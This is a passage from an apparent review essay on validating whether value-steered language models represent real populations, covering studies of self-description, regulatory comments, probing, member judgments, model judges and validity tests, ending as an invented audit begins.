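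The average correlation between the models' self-descriptions and the human ratings was 0.09, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Only verbosity showed a sizeable correlation, at 0.40, and that estimate was uncertain with 25 models. The ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78, so noise in them doesn't explain the low average. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but the raters found it slightly more guarded than average.

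Contreras compared 25 models with one another, whereas steering changes a single model. If each model's self-description is off by its own fixed amount, ranking the models by self-description could be nearly useless for predicting their conduct, even if steering one model to describe itself as less cautious also made it act less cautiously. Contreras's result is therefore compatible with the transfer Nie and colleagues found. But it undermines any claim that a model behaves like a population because its absolute questionnaire score matches theirs. The result also concerns an assistant's habits, and might not hold for religious or political values.

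Contreras also had other language models rate the replies. For responsiveness, the tested models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with those ratings but only at 0.18 with the human ones. The evidence for this difference is a single test that only just reached significance ($p = 0.04$). If the difference is real, a developer who used a language model to judge a steered model's behaviour could find that it matched the model's self-description when human observers would not.

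Asking a model to think first does not seem to close the gap between the values it states and what it writes. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) found a consistent mismatch across 4,941 scenarios between the values that models expressed and the dialogue they then wrote, even when they reasoned explicitly about their values. Checking and rewriting the finished dialogue helped more than intervening in the reasoning.

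### Writing as a member of a group

Public comments on American regulations are a record of real behaviour against which steered models can be tested. Before adopting a rule, a federal agency publishes a proposal and invites anyone to comment. For *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million such comments and built a benchmark from 558 proposals. Five models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-5, read each proposal and wrote comments on how it should change, once with a plain prompt and once under each of seven personas, such as a labour union, an industry representative or an advocacy organisation. Other language models then split the human and simulated comments into separate claims and judged which claims matched.

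With the plain prompt, 18 to 30 per cent of the models' claims also appeared in real comments, depending on the model. Personas changed this share by at most 2.2 percentage points. A much larger share of the models' lines of argument and features of style, 65 to 82 per cent, also appeared in real comments.

Personas raised the share of human claims that the models reproduced by 12 to 27 percentage points (from 38 to 60 per cent for GPT-5). But this was mostly because four of the five models wrote three to six times as many claims under personas, and a longer list will cover more of what people said whether or not it reflects any understanding of them.

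Spangher and colleagues conclude that a persona changes a model's stance much more than it changes which real arguments the model makes. For example, about three-quarters of unions' claims in the benchmark concerned safety, compared with 6 per cent of the models' claims. The models' claims were mainly about procedure, which accounted for 60 per cent of GPT-5-mini's claims and 16 per cent of the human ones, and they almost never drew on personal experience. The change in stance was also modest for some models. Among claims that addressed the same point as a real union claim, personas changed the rate of agreement by a few percentage points for the GPT models and by 10 to 18 points for the Llama models. These figures pool all seven personas, so they may understate the effect of the union persona alone.

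Giving the model information helped more than giving it a persona. When the researchers supplied GPT-5 with facts and evidence from comments on other proposals, the share of its claims that people had also made rose from 18.1 to 24.7 per cent, compared with 20.3 per cent under the personas. The models could apparently predict which side a union would take but not what it would say about a particular rule.

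The benchmark's main results don't show what share of one person's claims other commenters also made, so it is hard to tell how far 18 to 30 per cent falls short of a human standard. The commenters are also not a random sample. Verba warned that governments hear mostly from those who write, and the commenters are such people, so matching them would not mean matching the public. Personas may also work better outside legal writing. Spangher and colleagues suggest that the formal language of a proposed rule makes a model write more like lawyers and officials, but they did not test this explanation.

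### What the model contains and what it uses

A model that fails to act like a group might know too little about the group, or might have the knowledge and not use it. Outside behaviour can't distinguish these cases, so Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, looked inside Mistral-7B, a small open model. The title names three properties that information about a group can have:

- It is readable if a simple program can recover the group's opinions from the model's activations.
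- It is faithfully arranged if groups with similar opinions have similar activations, and groups with different opinions have different ones.
- It is used if the model's answers depend on it.

Robbani tested whether a group's survey answers can be read from Mistral's activations by training a probe, a simple statistical model, to predict them. The probe used activations from one attention head, a small component that carries information between words, and predicted answers for groups left out of its training. Its predictions were 21 to 31 per cent closer to the real survey answers than Mistral's own answers, which confirms earlier work in which probes outperformed a model's replies.

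The test of faithful arrangement used 169 groups that combine two characteristics, such as Democrats aged 18 to 29 or Asian Hindus. For every pair of groups of the same type, Robbani measured how much their answers differed in Pew Research Center surveys and how much the model's activations differed when a prompt described each group. If young and middle-aged Democrats answer alike and older Republicans answer differently, the activations for these groups should differ in the same way wherever the model represents them faithfully. Robbani compared the two sets of differences at 1,089 places in the model and corrected for choosing the best place afterwards. The rank correlation reached about 0.6 for groups defined by age and party, or by education and income, but only 0.2 to 0.3 for those defined by race and religion. Qwen3-8B showed a very similar pattern of correlations.

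Finally, Robbani tested by intervention whether the model uses its internal map when it answers. Replacing the entire identity in the prompt moved Mistral's predicted answers towards the new group's real answers by about 0.004 on average, compared with a total error of about 0.37. In one example, two age groups' real answers differed by 11 percentage points, but swapping their descriptions changed the prediction by 1.7 points. Robbani also used a finer method, activation patching, which copies activations from a run about one group into a run about another and checks whether the answer shifts towards the first group's. The patches were applied to one layer, at the words that state the identity. The effect was clearest for race combined with political ideology, where the internal map was among the least faithful. For age and party, where the map was among the most faithful, the effect was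 not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

Finding an accurate representation of a population inside a model with interpretability methods therefore does not show that the model uses it. A developer who found a good representation of Jordan's regions and religions would still have to change it and check whether the model's answers changed to match. Steering can also work poorly at a location that represents the population faithfully. When Robbani patched only the most consistently faithful attention head, the answers for race and religion moved slightly away from the target group on average, and patching random heads gave better results in all 12 pairs tested.

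The map was less informative than its correlations suggest. The probe still had a larger error than a prediction that ignored the group and used the average answer of other groups to the same question (0.211 against 0.133 for age and party). The map is faithful across hundreds of questions taken together, but on individual questions the probe recovered almost nothing about which groups agreed more and which less. The comparison also uses only distances, so, as with the structure score in Population Fidelity, a map with its two ends reversed would score just as well.

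Robbani ran the patching experiments only on Mistral-7B, with 12 pairs of groups for each combination of characteristics, and read the answers from the probabilities of the option letters. A weak effect from patching one layer could also mean that other layers hold the same information. Larger models may use identity more. In the study by da Silva and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Terra reproduced a good part of the differences between groups in religious attendance, so it must have used information about who was answering.

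### The human gap

Defenders of steering can reply that people don't act consistently on their stated values either. A person may call family very important and still work every weekend. If Jordanians' survey answers predict their choices only loosely, a model that represents Jordanians should also act only loosely in line with its stated values, and the fair standard for it is the consistency people show rather than perfect consistency.

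*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin et al., 2026) measured the gap between stated values and choices in both people and models, using the same test. The test drew on 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and offered four possible actions at a time, each reflecting a different Schwartz value. Ten models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 47 people in the United States chose actions and also filled in a standard questionnaire on the same values. The correlation between questionnaire answers and choices was 0.41 for the people and 0.32 for the models.

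On this evidence, the link between stated values and choices can be weak in people as well as in language models. In Dang and colleagues' study, Vietnamese respondents' survey answers were related to their choices on some items but not on others. The correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that Shen and colleagues found therefore look less damning than they would if people's stated values and choices correlated perfectly.

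The comparison is rough, though. Each profile has only ten values, so a difference of 0.09 could easily be due to chance. Also, when the researchers repeated scenarios with the options in a new order, the people gave the same answer to only 69 per cent of them, and this inconsistency lowers their correlation.

A gap of similar size doesn't make the models similar to the people, either. The ten models made almost identical choices, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between every pair, while the correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. The models' average choices matched the people's almost perfectly (0.99), so here too, comparing only the averages would miss the models' lack of variety.

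These ten models were unsteered, and steering can make the gap too small. Huang and colleagues also had four of the models answer as a person who strongly held a given value. The models did slightly worse than when they only had to identify the action that fitted the value, which the researchers interpret as resistance to role-play. But they still picked the matching action about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random choice, and few people follow one value that consistently.

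*Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes one test in which GPT-4o played an IT worker choosing between the gym and rest after an exhausting day. The character scored 0.9 for self-direction and 0.2 for love of pleasure, and the model chose the gym almost every time. When the researchers raised the love of pleasure score to 0.6, it still chose the gym in 93 per cent of trials. Many people who value self-direction would have gone home to rest. To judge whether a steered model acts like a population, researchers therefore need to know how often people in that population depart from their stated values, and in which situations.

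## Can members of the population confirm it?

Researchers can't judge whether a steered model acts like a population without knowing how that population acts, and its members are the obvious people to ask. Jordanians, for example, could read the answers a model gives as a Jordanian and say whether it portrays them accurately. Researchers have begun to try this with other populations, and the same model can do well or badly depending on what members are asked. They can be asked what they value themselves, what they think others around them value, which of several answers they like best, or whether a text feels true to their community.

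### Personal and perceived values

In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) separated the first two questions. Their dataset, Re3Culture, covers more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, with over 150 from each country. They hired local annotation firms because Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants, had only dozens of suitable people for China and Singapore and hundreds for Japan and South Korea.

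To qualify, a person needed a consistent attachment to the culture across nationality, ethnicity, country of residence, length of residence, main language, family background and self-reported identity. Participants also had to be at least somewhat familiar with language models. The team then selected qualified people in batches, each time favouring groups that still had few participants. They balanced age and gender everywhere, and also balanced region in China, big cities and other areas in Japan and South Korea, and ethnicity in Singapore. They aimed to include enough people from each group and do not claim to match national proportions.

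Participants filled in Schwartz's and Hofstede's questionnaires, wrote down principles of proper behaviour, and answered everyday questions after ranking the values that mattered for each. They worked from two perspectives, which they had to keep separate. They reported what they themselves considered important or right from the personal perspective, and what they believed their culture broadly expects today, even where they disagreed, from the perceived-community perspective.

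People's views can differ a great deal from what others in their country believe those views to be. Suppose 60 per cent of a country's people accept unmarried couples living together, but most of them believe that only 30 per cent do. A model that says yes 60 per cent of the time when asked whether this is acceptable represents their views correctly. But if researchers showed people its answers and asked whether their country thinks like this, most would say the model was too liberal and would prefer one that said yes 30 per cent of the time.

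Yao and colleagues found that simulated profiles lay closer to the perceived values than to the personal ones in nearly all the cultures they evaluated. This fits the critics' suspicion that steered models copy a group's public image. It also means that members might confirm a model only because they share its mistaken image of the group. Perceived values are still the right target for some uses. Someone who asks a chatbot how to behave at a Korean funeral needs to know what other people will expect.

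The simulations also fitted adults under 45 better than older ones. In Singapore, they fitted the Chinese, Malay and Indian communities better than smaller groups such as Eurasians. Naming the culture in the prompt improved the match, but random subsets of the real participants came closer to the full sample than any simulation did. That comparison favours the humans, since each subset is drawn from the full sample.

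### Questionnaires and situations

Members might also confirm a model's general values and still object to its advice. Yao and colleagues tested how well a person's questionnaire answers predict their priorities in a particular case. For example, if someone's answers put security above tradition, and both mattered in a question about caring for a parent, the researchers checked whether the person ranked them in the same order there. The answers predicted the right order in about 53 per cent of such comparisons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

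Questionnaires from people with very different values did worse, so the extra 3 points are probably not just luck. The 53 per cent figure may also understate the true link. The questionnaire has only 21 items for ten values, and a language model had to translate the values participants named into Schwartz's categories, both of which add error.

Participants' priorities also changed with the topic. They gave conformity more weight than self-direction on law, rights and social justice (0.201 against 0.153), but gave self-direction far more weight on personal life choices (0.361 against 0.115). A single value profile can't reproduce both rankings, so members who approve a model's questionnaire answers have approved little of what it would tell a user.

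Participants helped decide which situations the test covered. They could use a question only if they rated it at least 4 for its importance in their culture, for how differently other cultures would answer it, and for how likely it was to come up in real life. *TALES* (2025), in which people from across India helped classify cultural errors in model-written stories, observes that developers make almost all such evaluation decisions themselves.

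But participants saw only questions on which language models playing members of different cultures had given noticeably different answers. An issue that divides Koreans from Japanese would probably have been dropped if the models answered identically for both. Requiring other cultures to answer differently also favours questions on which people believe their culture is special. The dataset is therefore better suited to comparing answers on contested matters than to estimating how different the four cultures are overall.

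### Preference and representation

Chatbot developers usually just ask people which of several responses they prefer. To see whether such choices reveal values, Yao and colleagues analysed PRISM, an older dataset in which 1,500 people from many countries talked with language models, rated the responses and explained their ratings. They limited their analysis to conversations about values or controversial subjects. Even there, only 11.4 per cent of the explanations mentioned agreement with the response's values, while 55.7 per cent mentioned helpfulness, 29.5 per cent factual accuracy and 17.4 per cent fluency.

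Only 10.4 per cent of explanations mentioned values when the two responses differed most in the values they expressed. Some people may have cared about values without saying so. A religious person who calls a reply to a bereavement "helpful" may mean that it respects their faith. The 11.4 per cent is therefore a low estimate of how often values influenced the choice. But a developer who sees only which response people chose can't tell whether values influenced them.

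Wu and Piper (2026) show in *Lessons Without Borders?* how much preference and representation can differ. They took plot summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country and language, and machine-translated every summary into all 14 languages. Three people from each language group then wrote a moral for each story, for a total of 588. Seven models did the same, instructed to answer as a native speaker from the relevant country.

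The morals from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were more similar to people's morals than people's morals were to one another. This sounds like excellent representation, but an average answer will do well on such a test. If people's answers $x_i$ scatter around a centre $c$ with variance $\sigma^2$, then for two different people $i$ and $j$

$$E\,|x_i - x_j|^2 = 2\sigma^2, \qquad E\,|x_i - c|^2 = \sigma^2$$

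Measured by squared distance, the central answer is half as far from a typical person's answer as another person's is. A model that always gave the central answer would therefore resemble people more closely than any person does, but would show none of their variety. The morals that models gave for stories did vary less across languages than the human ones. For one story, GPT-4o used the word "justice" or its equivalent in 12 of the 14 languages.

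Wu and Piper then showed readers pairs of morals for five of the stories and collected over 2,100 choices. Readers preferred GPT-4o's morals in every condition, even when the alternative was by someone from their own country and language who had read the same story. When both morals were human, readers slightly favoured the one from their own culture. This suggests they noticed cultural closeness, but other qualities of the model's morals outweighed it. Readers may have preferred the model's morals partly because the models stated widely shared values more plainly. When GPT-4o sorted the morals by Schwartz's ten values, it found none of them in 36 per cent of the human morals, compared with under 3 per cent of the models'.

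Preference is good evidence that people would be content to use a model, but poor evidence that the model represents them. A model could give all 14 groups the same well-phrased moral and win most comparisons in each group without reflecting any differences between them.

The study provides weaker evidence about culture than about variety. Two people from the same language group wrote only slightly more similar morals than two people from different groups. Similarity between groups was 0.42, and similarity within groups was only 0.011 higher, a difference that could be due to chance ($p = 0.054$). Most of the variety the models lost was therefore probably disagreement between individuals. The study also used only one story per country and treated crowd workers' location and language as a proxy for culture. The researchers replaced about 12 per cent of the human morals because they looked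 machine-written, which could have exaggerated the gap between people and models, but the results held when they restored the discarded morals.

### What the choices leave out

People can express a preference only among the responses they see. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, using samples that the polling company YouGov matched to each national population. Each person saw 20 everyday chatbot requests and chose among four responses to each. One was an ordinary response from a Llama model. For the other three, the researchers selected two from opposite ends of a value dimension, usually one of the two axes of the cultural map, and one that was balanced.

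In all five countries, people's choices were spread widely around the balanced middle. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 unsteered models, and a GPT-4o judge placed the responses on the same axes. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell in the secular and self-expressive corner, and only 41 per cent of people scored at or above the lowest model score on both axes. The other 59 per cent were more traditional than every model, put more weight on survival values than every model, or both.

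People probably disagree less than the spread of scores suggests. Each participant answered 20 requests, only about seven per axis. Picking at random among the three selected responses would produce scores with a standard deviation of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, so even a population with no real disagreement would look fairly varied. This noise can't explain why the models all lean the same way while people centre on the middle.

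Models' lean away from traditional values matters for anyone who wants members of a population to guide steering. When a model produced four responses to the same request, on average only 15 per cent of the sets included a traditional one. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user writes that they are struggling with a loss. If all four replies are secular, a devout person has to choose one of them, and the dataset records a preference for a secular reply. Training on such data fails to teach the model what devout people want. Zhang and colleagues found that asking one model for four responses with diverse values raised the share of sets with a traditional option to 60 per cent. Methods that had failed to steer a model toward traditional values worked much better with these sets.

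### What people find important in their culture

An open question lets people give answers that a fixed set of options might leave out. *Cultural Authenticity* (MacMurray van Liemt, Davani and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, used answers from people in nine countries who were asked which artefacts, practices or other attributes of their culture they considered most important. A language model sorted these answers into categories such as cuisine, customs and communication. The researchers then had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku write about each country's culture in response to 85 kinds of prompt, and counted how often each category came up.

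People concentrated on a few topics. On average, 45 per cent of their mentions were of architecture and physical spaces and 14 per cent were of customs, with large differences between countries. Communication made up 14 per cent of mentions in South Korea but under 1 per cent in India. The models covered nearly all topics about equally. GPT-4o and Claude matched people's priorities less well as a country's cultural distance from the United States increased, but Gemini showed no such trend.

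The three models' errors were almost identical, with correlations of about 0.97, which MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues attribute to a bias in the data and methods that developers share. A simpler explanation is that every model spread its mentions evenly over the categories. An error here is the model's share for a category minus the human share. If each of the 11 categories gets about 9 per cent, every model falls about 36 points short of the human figure for architecture. The models' errors will then correlate almost perfectly, whatever caused the even spread. The long format alone may have caused it, since an essay on Italian culture will mention food, art and buildings, while a person answering a survey names one or two things.

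The human figures also depend on how the survey question was worded and how the answers were coded. The question mentions artefacts first, which may lead people to think of objects. In one of the researchers' examples, an Indian respondent named two Hindu temple sites and the answer was coded as architecture, though the person may have cared more about worship than about buildings. Checkers approved 97 per cent of the labels in a sample, but a label can be accurate and still miss why someone gave the answer. The study still shows that members' priorities can differ from a model's portrait of them even when every fact in the portrait is right.

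### Model judges in place of members

Asking members is slow and expensive, so many researchers have a language model score the answers instead. Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cultural Alignment*, tested this substitute in five African communities. Seven models wrote 199 short illustrated stories about living with diabetes, each for a character from one of the communities. Nineteen members scored the stories about their own community from 0 to 100 for cultural fit. Five other models, including GPT-5.5, scored the same stories with the same instructions.

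| Community | Agreement among members | Correlation between judges and members |
|---|---|---|
| Hausa (Nigeria) | 0.81 | 0.67 to 0.80 |
| Luo (Kenya) | 0.60 to 0.63 | 0.82 to 0.89 |
| Kikuyu (Kenya) | 0.60 to 0.63 | 0.50 to 0.64 |
| AmaXhosa (South Africa) | 0.60 to 0.63 | 0.26 to 0.40 |
| Xichangana (Mozambique) | 0.33 | 0.39 to 0.51 |

Any of the five judges would have been a fair substitute for members in ranking the Luo stories, but none had a statistically significant correlation with members' scores for the AmaXhosa stories after correction for the number of tests. Disagreement among members can't explain the difference, because the Luo and AmaXhosa members agreed with one another about equally well. With around four raters per community, the members' average scores should be reliable enough for a perfect judge to reach a correlation of about 0.9.

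The judges' absolute scores were even less reliable. Members gave the Xichangana stories an average of 24.5, while the judges gave them between 60 and 69, or 35 to 45 points too high. Two judges, GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.6, scored the Kikuyu stories 14 to 16 points too low. A developer who used GPT-5.5 to compare how well a model serves the two communities would misjudge the difference by roughly 50 to 60 points.

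Members notice problems that a judge can miss. One member pointed out that the Xichangana stories, which were in Portuguese, used the gerund as Brazilians typically do. Another objected to a character who kept his hat on in a hospital, which is disrespectful there. An AmaXhosa member found a traditional dance described as a food. Some stories had no errors, but members marked them down because they could have come from any culture. A judge that scores stories mainly on familiar names and foods would overrate many of these, though the study did not test what the judges relied on.

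A constant bias is easy to correct by subtracting it, but measuring it takes ratings from the community in question. The bias for the Kikuyu stories would not have helped correct the Xichangana scores. Ochieng and colleagues therefore recommend checking a judge against members' ratings in each community before relying on it. They gave the judges no examples of members' ratings, though examples might have improved the scores. The Xichangana stories were the only ones not in English, so the overrating could come from the language as much as from the culture.

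The same caution applies to steering research that uses a model as judge. The GPT-4o judge in the five-country survey was 80 to 91 per cent accurate, but it was tested on responses the researchers had chosen to represent clear positions. It may do worse on ordinary responses, where values are less obvious.

### A local evaluation in Sri Lanka

*LKValues*, by Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues (2026), involved Sri Lankans at nearly every stage of building and testing a value-tuned model. The team surveyed 205 volunteers online in Sinhala, Tamil and English about 51 candidate values, and kept the 40 that more than half of them endorsed. They used language models to turn Sri Lankan news reports into about 150,000 training examples, each explaining how a situation supports one of the values. They then built a test of 1,000 items in Sinhala and English, each of which requires choosing which of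 two statements is justifiable. Sri Lankan students from several ethnic groups checked the test.

Training raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, from 61.0 to 86.3 per cent. Part of this gain came from better formatting, which is unrelated to values. Before training, 18.2 per cent of the model's answers were not in a usable format, but afterwards all were. About 75 per cent of the original model's usable answers were already correct, so formatting could account for about half of the gain. The same training data lowered the accuracy of Aya-Expanse-8B from 73.4 to 56.9 per cent.

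Gemma-4-31B scored 95.3 per cent without any Sri Lankan training, which suggests that the test mostly requires moral judgments that are common elsewhere. One item is about responding peacefully to a colleague who spreads false rumours, and the options are to spread rumours in return or to talk to the colleague calmly. Muthugala and colleagues accept that such values are widely shared, and they intended to test them in Sri Lankan settings. But because the values are widely shared, a high score can't show that a model represents Sri Lankans in particular, even though Sri Lankans confirmed the answers.

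The ranking of the models also changed with the task. When the task was to write an explanation of how a situation reflects a value, the tuned Aya model did best in English, although training had made it worse at choosing between statements. Sri Lankans who rated the Sinhala explanations preferred the fully retrained Qwen3.5-4B.

The survey shows how much members' answers depend on the wording of the question. The team noticed that many people called political freedom unimportant when asked about it by name, but supported it when the question described a situation. It is therefore hard to take at face value the findings that only 11 per cent of respondents endorsed democracy, 8 per cent opposition to corruption and 32 per cent peace. The cut-off at half also had less effect than it seems to, because the published list of keywords for preparing the training data still includes eight values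 that fell below it, among them peace and political freedom. "Peace" is also the official label of the test item about rumours.

### Who answers for a population

Of these studies, only the YouGov survey used samples matched to whole national populations. The others relied on people researchers could reach. Researchers found the African raters, all between 18 and 44, through local contacts and referrals. In the Sri Lankan survey, 162 of the 205 volunteers were Sinhalese and three were Burghers, a small community of partly European descent. Tamil speakers could answer the survey, but the training data and the test do not include Tamil. Re3Culture has broader coverage, but its participants had to know something about language models, which probably excluded many older and poorer people.

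Larger samples would not remove disagreement. In Re3Culture, demographic groups within a country differed on Schwartz's values nearly as much as the four countries did (0.306 against 0.354), although averages for small groups also vary more by chance. An average rating hides such differences. If half the members recognise themselves in a model's answers and half do not, the model may represent one part of the population well, or it may be mediocre for everyone. Ochieng and colleagues handled this better than most by holding focus groups about the stories on which members disagreed and letting members keep their original judgments after hearing the others.

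Individual members are also much better at finding errors than at confirming that a model has the right distribution of opinions. A Jordanian can tell at once that a greeting is wrong or a phrase sounds foreign, but can't tell from a model's answers whether 40 or 55 per cent of Jordanians share a view. Establishing that takes a survey of many members' own views. Even if members approved of a model's answers, their approval would not authorize anyone to use the model in their name.

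Finally, someone has to decide who counts as a member. Wu and Piper used location and fluency, Ochieng and colleagues used self-identification, experience of the region and use of the language, and Yao and colleagues used a combination of seven indicators. A Brazilian who has settled in Tokyo and speaks fluent Japanese would qualify under the first rule but might fail the third. A Korean who has lived in Berlin for twenty years would fail the first, though she may consider herself entirely Korean. Research cannot settle either case. A developer who reports that Koreans have confirmed a model is relying on a decision about who is Korean, and the people it excludes have good reason to dispute the result.

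## What a convincing validation would have to show

One researcher may find that a steered model has moved closer to Jordan's survey answers, and another that it still doesn't reproduce the differences between Jordanians. Both can be right, and they can argue indefinitely about what their results mean because they never agreed on what would count as representing Jordan. They could settle more of the dispute by agreeing on the tests, comparisons and pass marks before anyone sees a result. Psychologists call this an adversarial collaboration. Defenders of benchmark gains would have to name the failures that would make them withdraw the claim, and critics the successes that would satisfy them. People who think representation requires consent could take part too, as long as the claim under test is only that the model's answers resemble the population's.

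### Validity as an argument

An inspector can check a bathroom scale against a known weight, but nobody has a known value for how well a model represents Jordanians. Researchers therefore treat validity as an argument that draws on several kinds of evidence. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes the usual ones:

- Content evidence shows that a test covers the full scope of what it claims to measure, and not only the part that is easy to measure.
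- Criterion evidence shows that the score agrees with an outside standard, such as how the model performs in real use.
- Convergent evidence shows that the score agrees with other measures of related things.
- Discriminant evidence shows that the score does not also follow unrelated things, such as how well a model obeys formatting instructions.

Benchmark developers often skip this work. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4 per cent came with any evidence of construct validity, and 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most came with a definition of what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.

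Validation often goes wrong before anyone writes a question, because developers haven't defined precisely what they want to measure. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) distinguish four levels: a broad background concept, a precise version of it, the instrument that measures it, and the resulting measurements. They argue that researchers tend to go straight from the background concept to the instrument. "Jordanian values" is a background concept. A precise version might be the shares of Jordanian adults, in each region and age group, who would choose each answer to questions about family, religion and work. A developer who skips the precise version can easily base a claim about Jordanian culture on a good score on ten items.

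### Checks that need no true answer

Criterion evidence is often missing because no accepted standard exists. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) omits it for this reason. Economists have long had the same problem with goods that nobody sells, such as clean rivers. They ask people how they would vote on a policy at a given cost, and judge the answers by whether they change with factors that should matter and not with factors that shouldn't.

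Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, applied this method to six language models. They took a published survey about water quality and had each model advise a household of four on whether to vote for an improvement. The yearly tax ranged from $20 to $3,000, the household's income took three values, and the model voted ten times in each case. Nobody knows what cleaner water is worth to this household, but support should fall as the tax rises, a richer household should be willing to pay more, and a plan that adds to another plan should be worth at least as much as the original.

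Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 of its first-round trials, even at $3,000 a year on an income of $75,000. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, the newest models in the study, passed every check of this kind that the researchers could score. Yet their estimates of what the improvements were worth averaged about four and six times those of real households, respectively. Alexander and Kling say that passing shows a model's answers are coherent but doesn't show that they are correct.

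Similar checks would work for a model told to answer as a Jordanian:

- If the prompt adds that the respondent prays every day, the importance of God should rise. If it adds the respondent's favourite colour, nothing should change.
- A respondent who accepts abortion whenever a woman wants one should also accept it when her life is in danger.
- Replacing Jordan with Sweden should change the answers about God a great deal, and those about the importance of family, on which countries hardly differ, very little.

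These checks take little work because most of them need no new human data. But real people contradict themselves, and a steered model is supposed to imitate people, so the fair standard is how often real respondents break the same rule. Alexander and Kling avoided this complication by casting the model as an adviser, for whom an inconsistency is a mistake. The checks can rule a model out, but they cannot show that it represents anyone, because a model with a coherent stereotype of Jordanians could pass all three.

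### A sequence of tests

A fuller validation would add human evidence in six steps, each of which removes a rival explanation for a good benchmark score.

| Step | What the auditor does | Rival explanation it removes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the claim and its use | Writes down which people, questions and decisions the claim covers | The developer chose the claim to fit the results |
| 2. Check reliability | Rewords prompts, reverses options and adds opposite items | The match depends on one wording or on a habit of agreeing |
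| 3. Use new questions in a new survey wave | Registers predictions before the interviews begin | The model memorised the answers, or the developer fitted it to the old questions |
| 4. Score structure | Compares groups and combinations of opinions | Errors for different groups cancel out in the average |
| 5. Test open-ended behaviour | Compares the model's advice with people's advice on the same problems | The model recognises questionnaires and changes only its answers to them |
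| 6. Ask members, without telling them the source | Has people from the population judge texts by models and by people | The answers fit the statistics but would strike members as foreign or wrong |

The claim comes first because it determines how strict the other steps should be. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes a "Validity Case", a reasoned account of the evidence for each consequential claim. It argues that no single accuracy threshold can establish validity, because the evidence needed depends on how serious and reversible the errors would be. A research team choosing between draft survey questions can tolerate errors that would be unacceptable to a ministry deciding where to close schools. The paper also warns against averaging the results into one score, which can hide a serious weakness. A model should therefore pass every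 step that its claim depends on.

For reliability, the auditor could set a limit on Nguyen and Ahmad's noise-to-signal ratio, with the spread between countries as the signal. Requiring reliability also protects the structure test, because a developer could easily make simulated people look more varied by adding randomness to their answers. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* found that noisier answers did not fix the missing diversity, but stable differences between simulated people helped.

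The third step requires new questions as well as a new wave, because opinions change slowly and a model that has memorized how Jordanians answered a question in 2018 may predict their next answer quite well. *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models* (2026) included a German election survey from early 2025, after the June 2024 training cutoff of one of its models, and used only the 2021 data to rank the questions it would test. The paper notes that published cutoffs can be wrong and that one of its models had no published cutoff. Registering predictions before the interviews avoids this uncertainty.

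Repeated surveys still help show what a model is doing. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) compares models with yearly surveys of cybersecurity staff from 2017 to 2025. If a model matches the surveys less closely in the years after its training cutoff, recall probably explains part of its earlier success. If its answers stay the same while people's answers change, it is not following the population.

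To check structure, an auditor can use Population Fidelity to measure the differences between groups, and correlations across complete questionnaires to see which opinions go together. The behaviour test needs problems that people from the population have also answered in their own words. In the last step, members of the population should see texts from the steered model, other models and real people in random order, so that their opinion of AI does not decide the outcome.

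### What to compare the score with

A score of 0.90 means little until an auditor knows what else would have reached it. Five comparisons are especially useful.

Comparing the steered model with the unsteered one shows how much of the match with the target population existed before steering. Comparing it with the same model steered to another country, using the same method and amount of data, shows how much of the gain comes from learning to answer surveys in general. A neighbouring country makes this second comparison a harder test, since a model can easily resemble Jordanians more than Swedes.

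A third comparison gives everyone the average answer. The auditor can test the national result against the average of all the other countries in the survey. For the differences within Jordan, the auditor can give every group the Jordanian average, as in da Silva and colleagues' baseline.

Shuffling the group labels tests whether the model matches the right answers to the right groups. The auditor keeps the model's answers but assigns them to groups at random, so the answers for young women in Amman might go to retired men in Irbid. If every group counts equally, the national average and the amount of variation stay the same. The auditor repeats this a thousand times. If the model's score with the original labels falls within the range of the shuffled scores, the test provides no evidence that the model can tell which group holds which views.

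Finally, the human ceiling shows how well a perfect model could do with the available data. When Bafna and colleagues split their Baltimore respondents into random halves, the halves' rankings of the new questions by average answer had a correlation of 0.98. GPT-4.1's correlation of 0.71 therefore reflects real errors. On differences between conservatives and liberals, the halves correlated at only 0.35, so the model's 0.08 is weak evidence of failure. On differences between city and county residents, GPT-4.1 predicted one half of the sample almost as well (0.82) as the other half did (0.88).

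An auditor can combine the ceiling with the best of the other comparisons:

$$g = \frac{S_{\text{steered}} - S_{\text{rival}}}{S_{\text{ceiling}} - S_{\text{rival}}}$$

Here $S_{\text{rival}}$ is the highest score among the simpler alternatives. The result $g$ is the share of the possible improvement over that score that the steered model achieved. It is 0 if the model did no better and 1 if it reached the ceiling.

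### An invented audit

In this invented example, a developer has fine-tuned a model on Jordanian survey answers and makes three claims: that the model estimates how Jordanian adults divide on questions about family, religion and work, that it reproduces the differences between regions and age groups, and that it gives the kind of advice Jordanians would give. A ministry wants to use it to try out policies.

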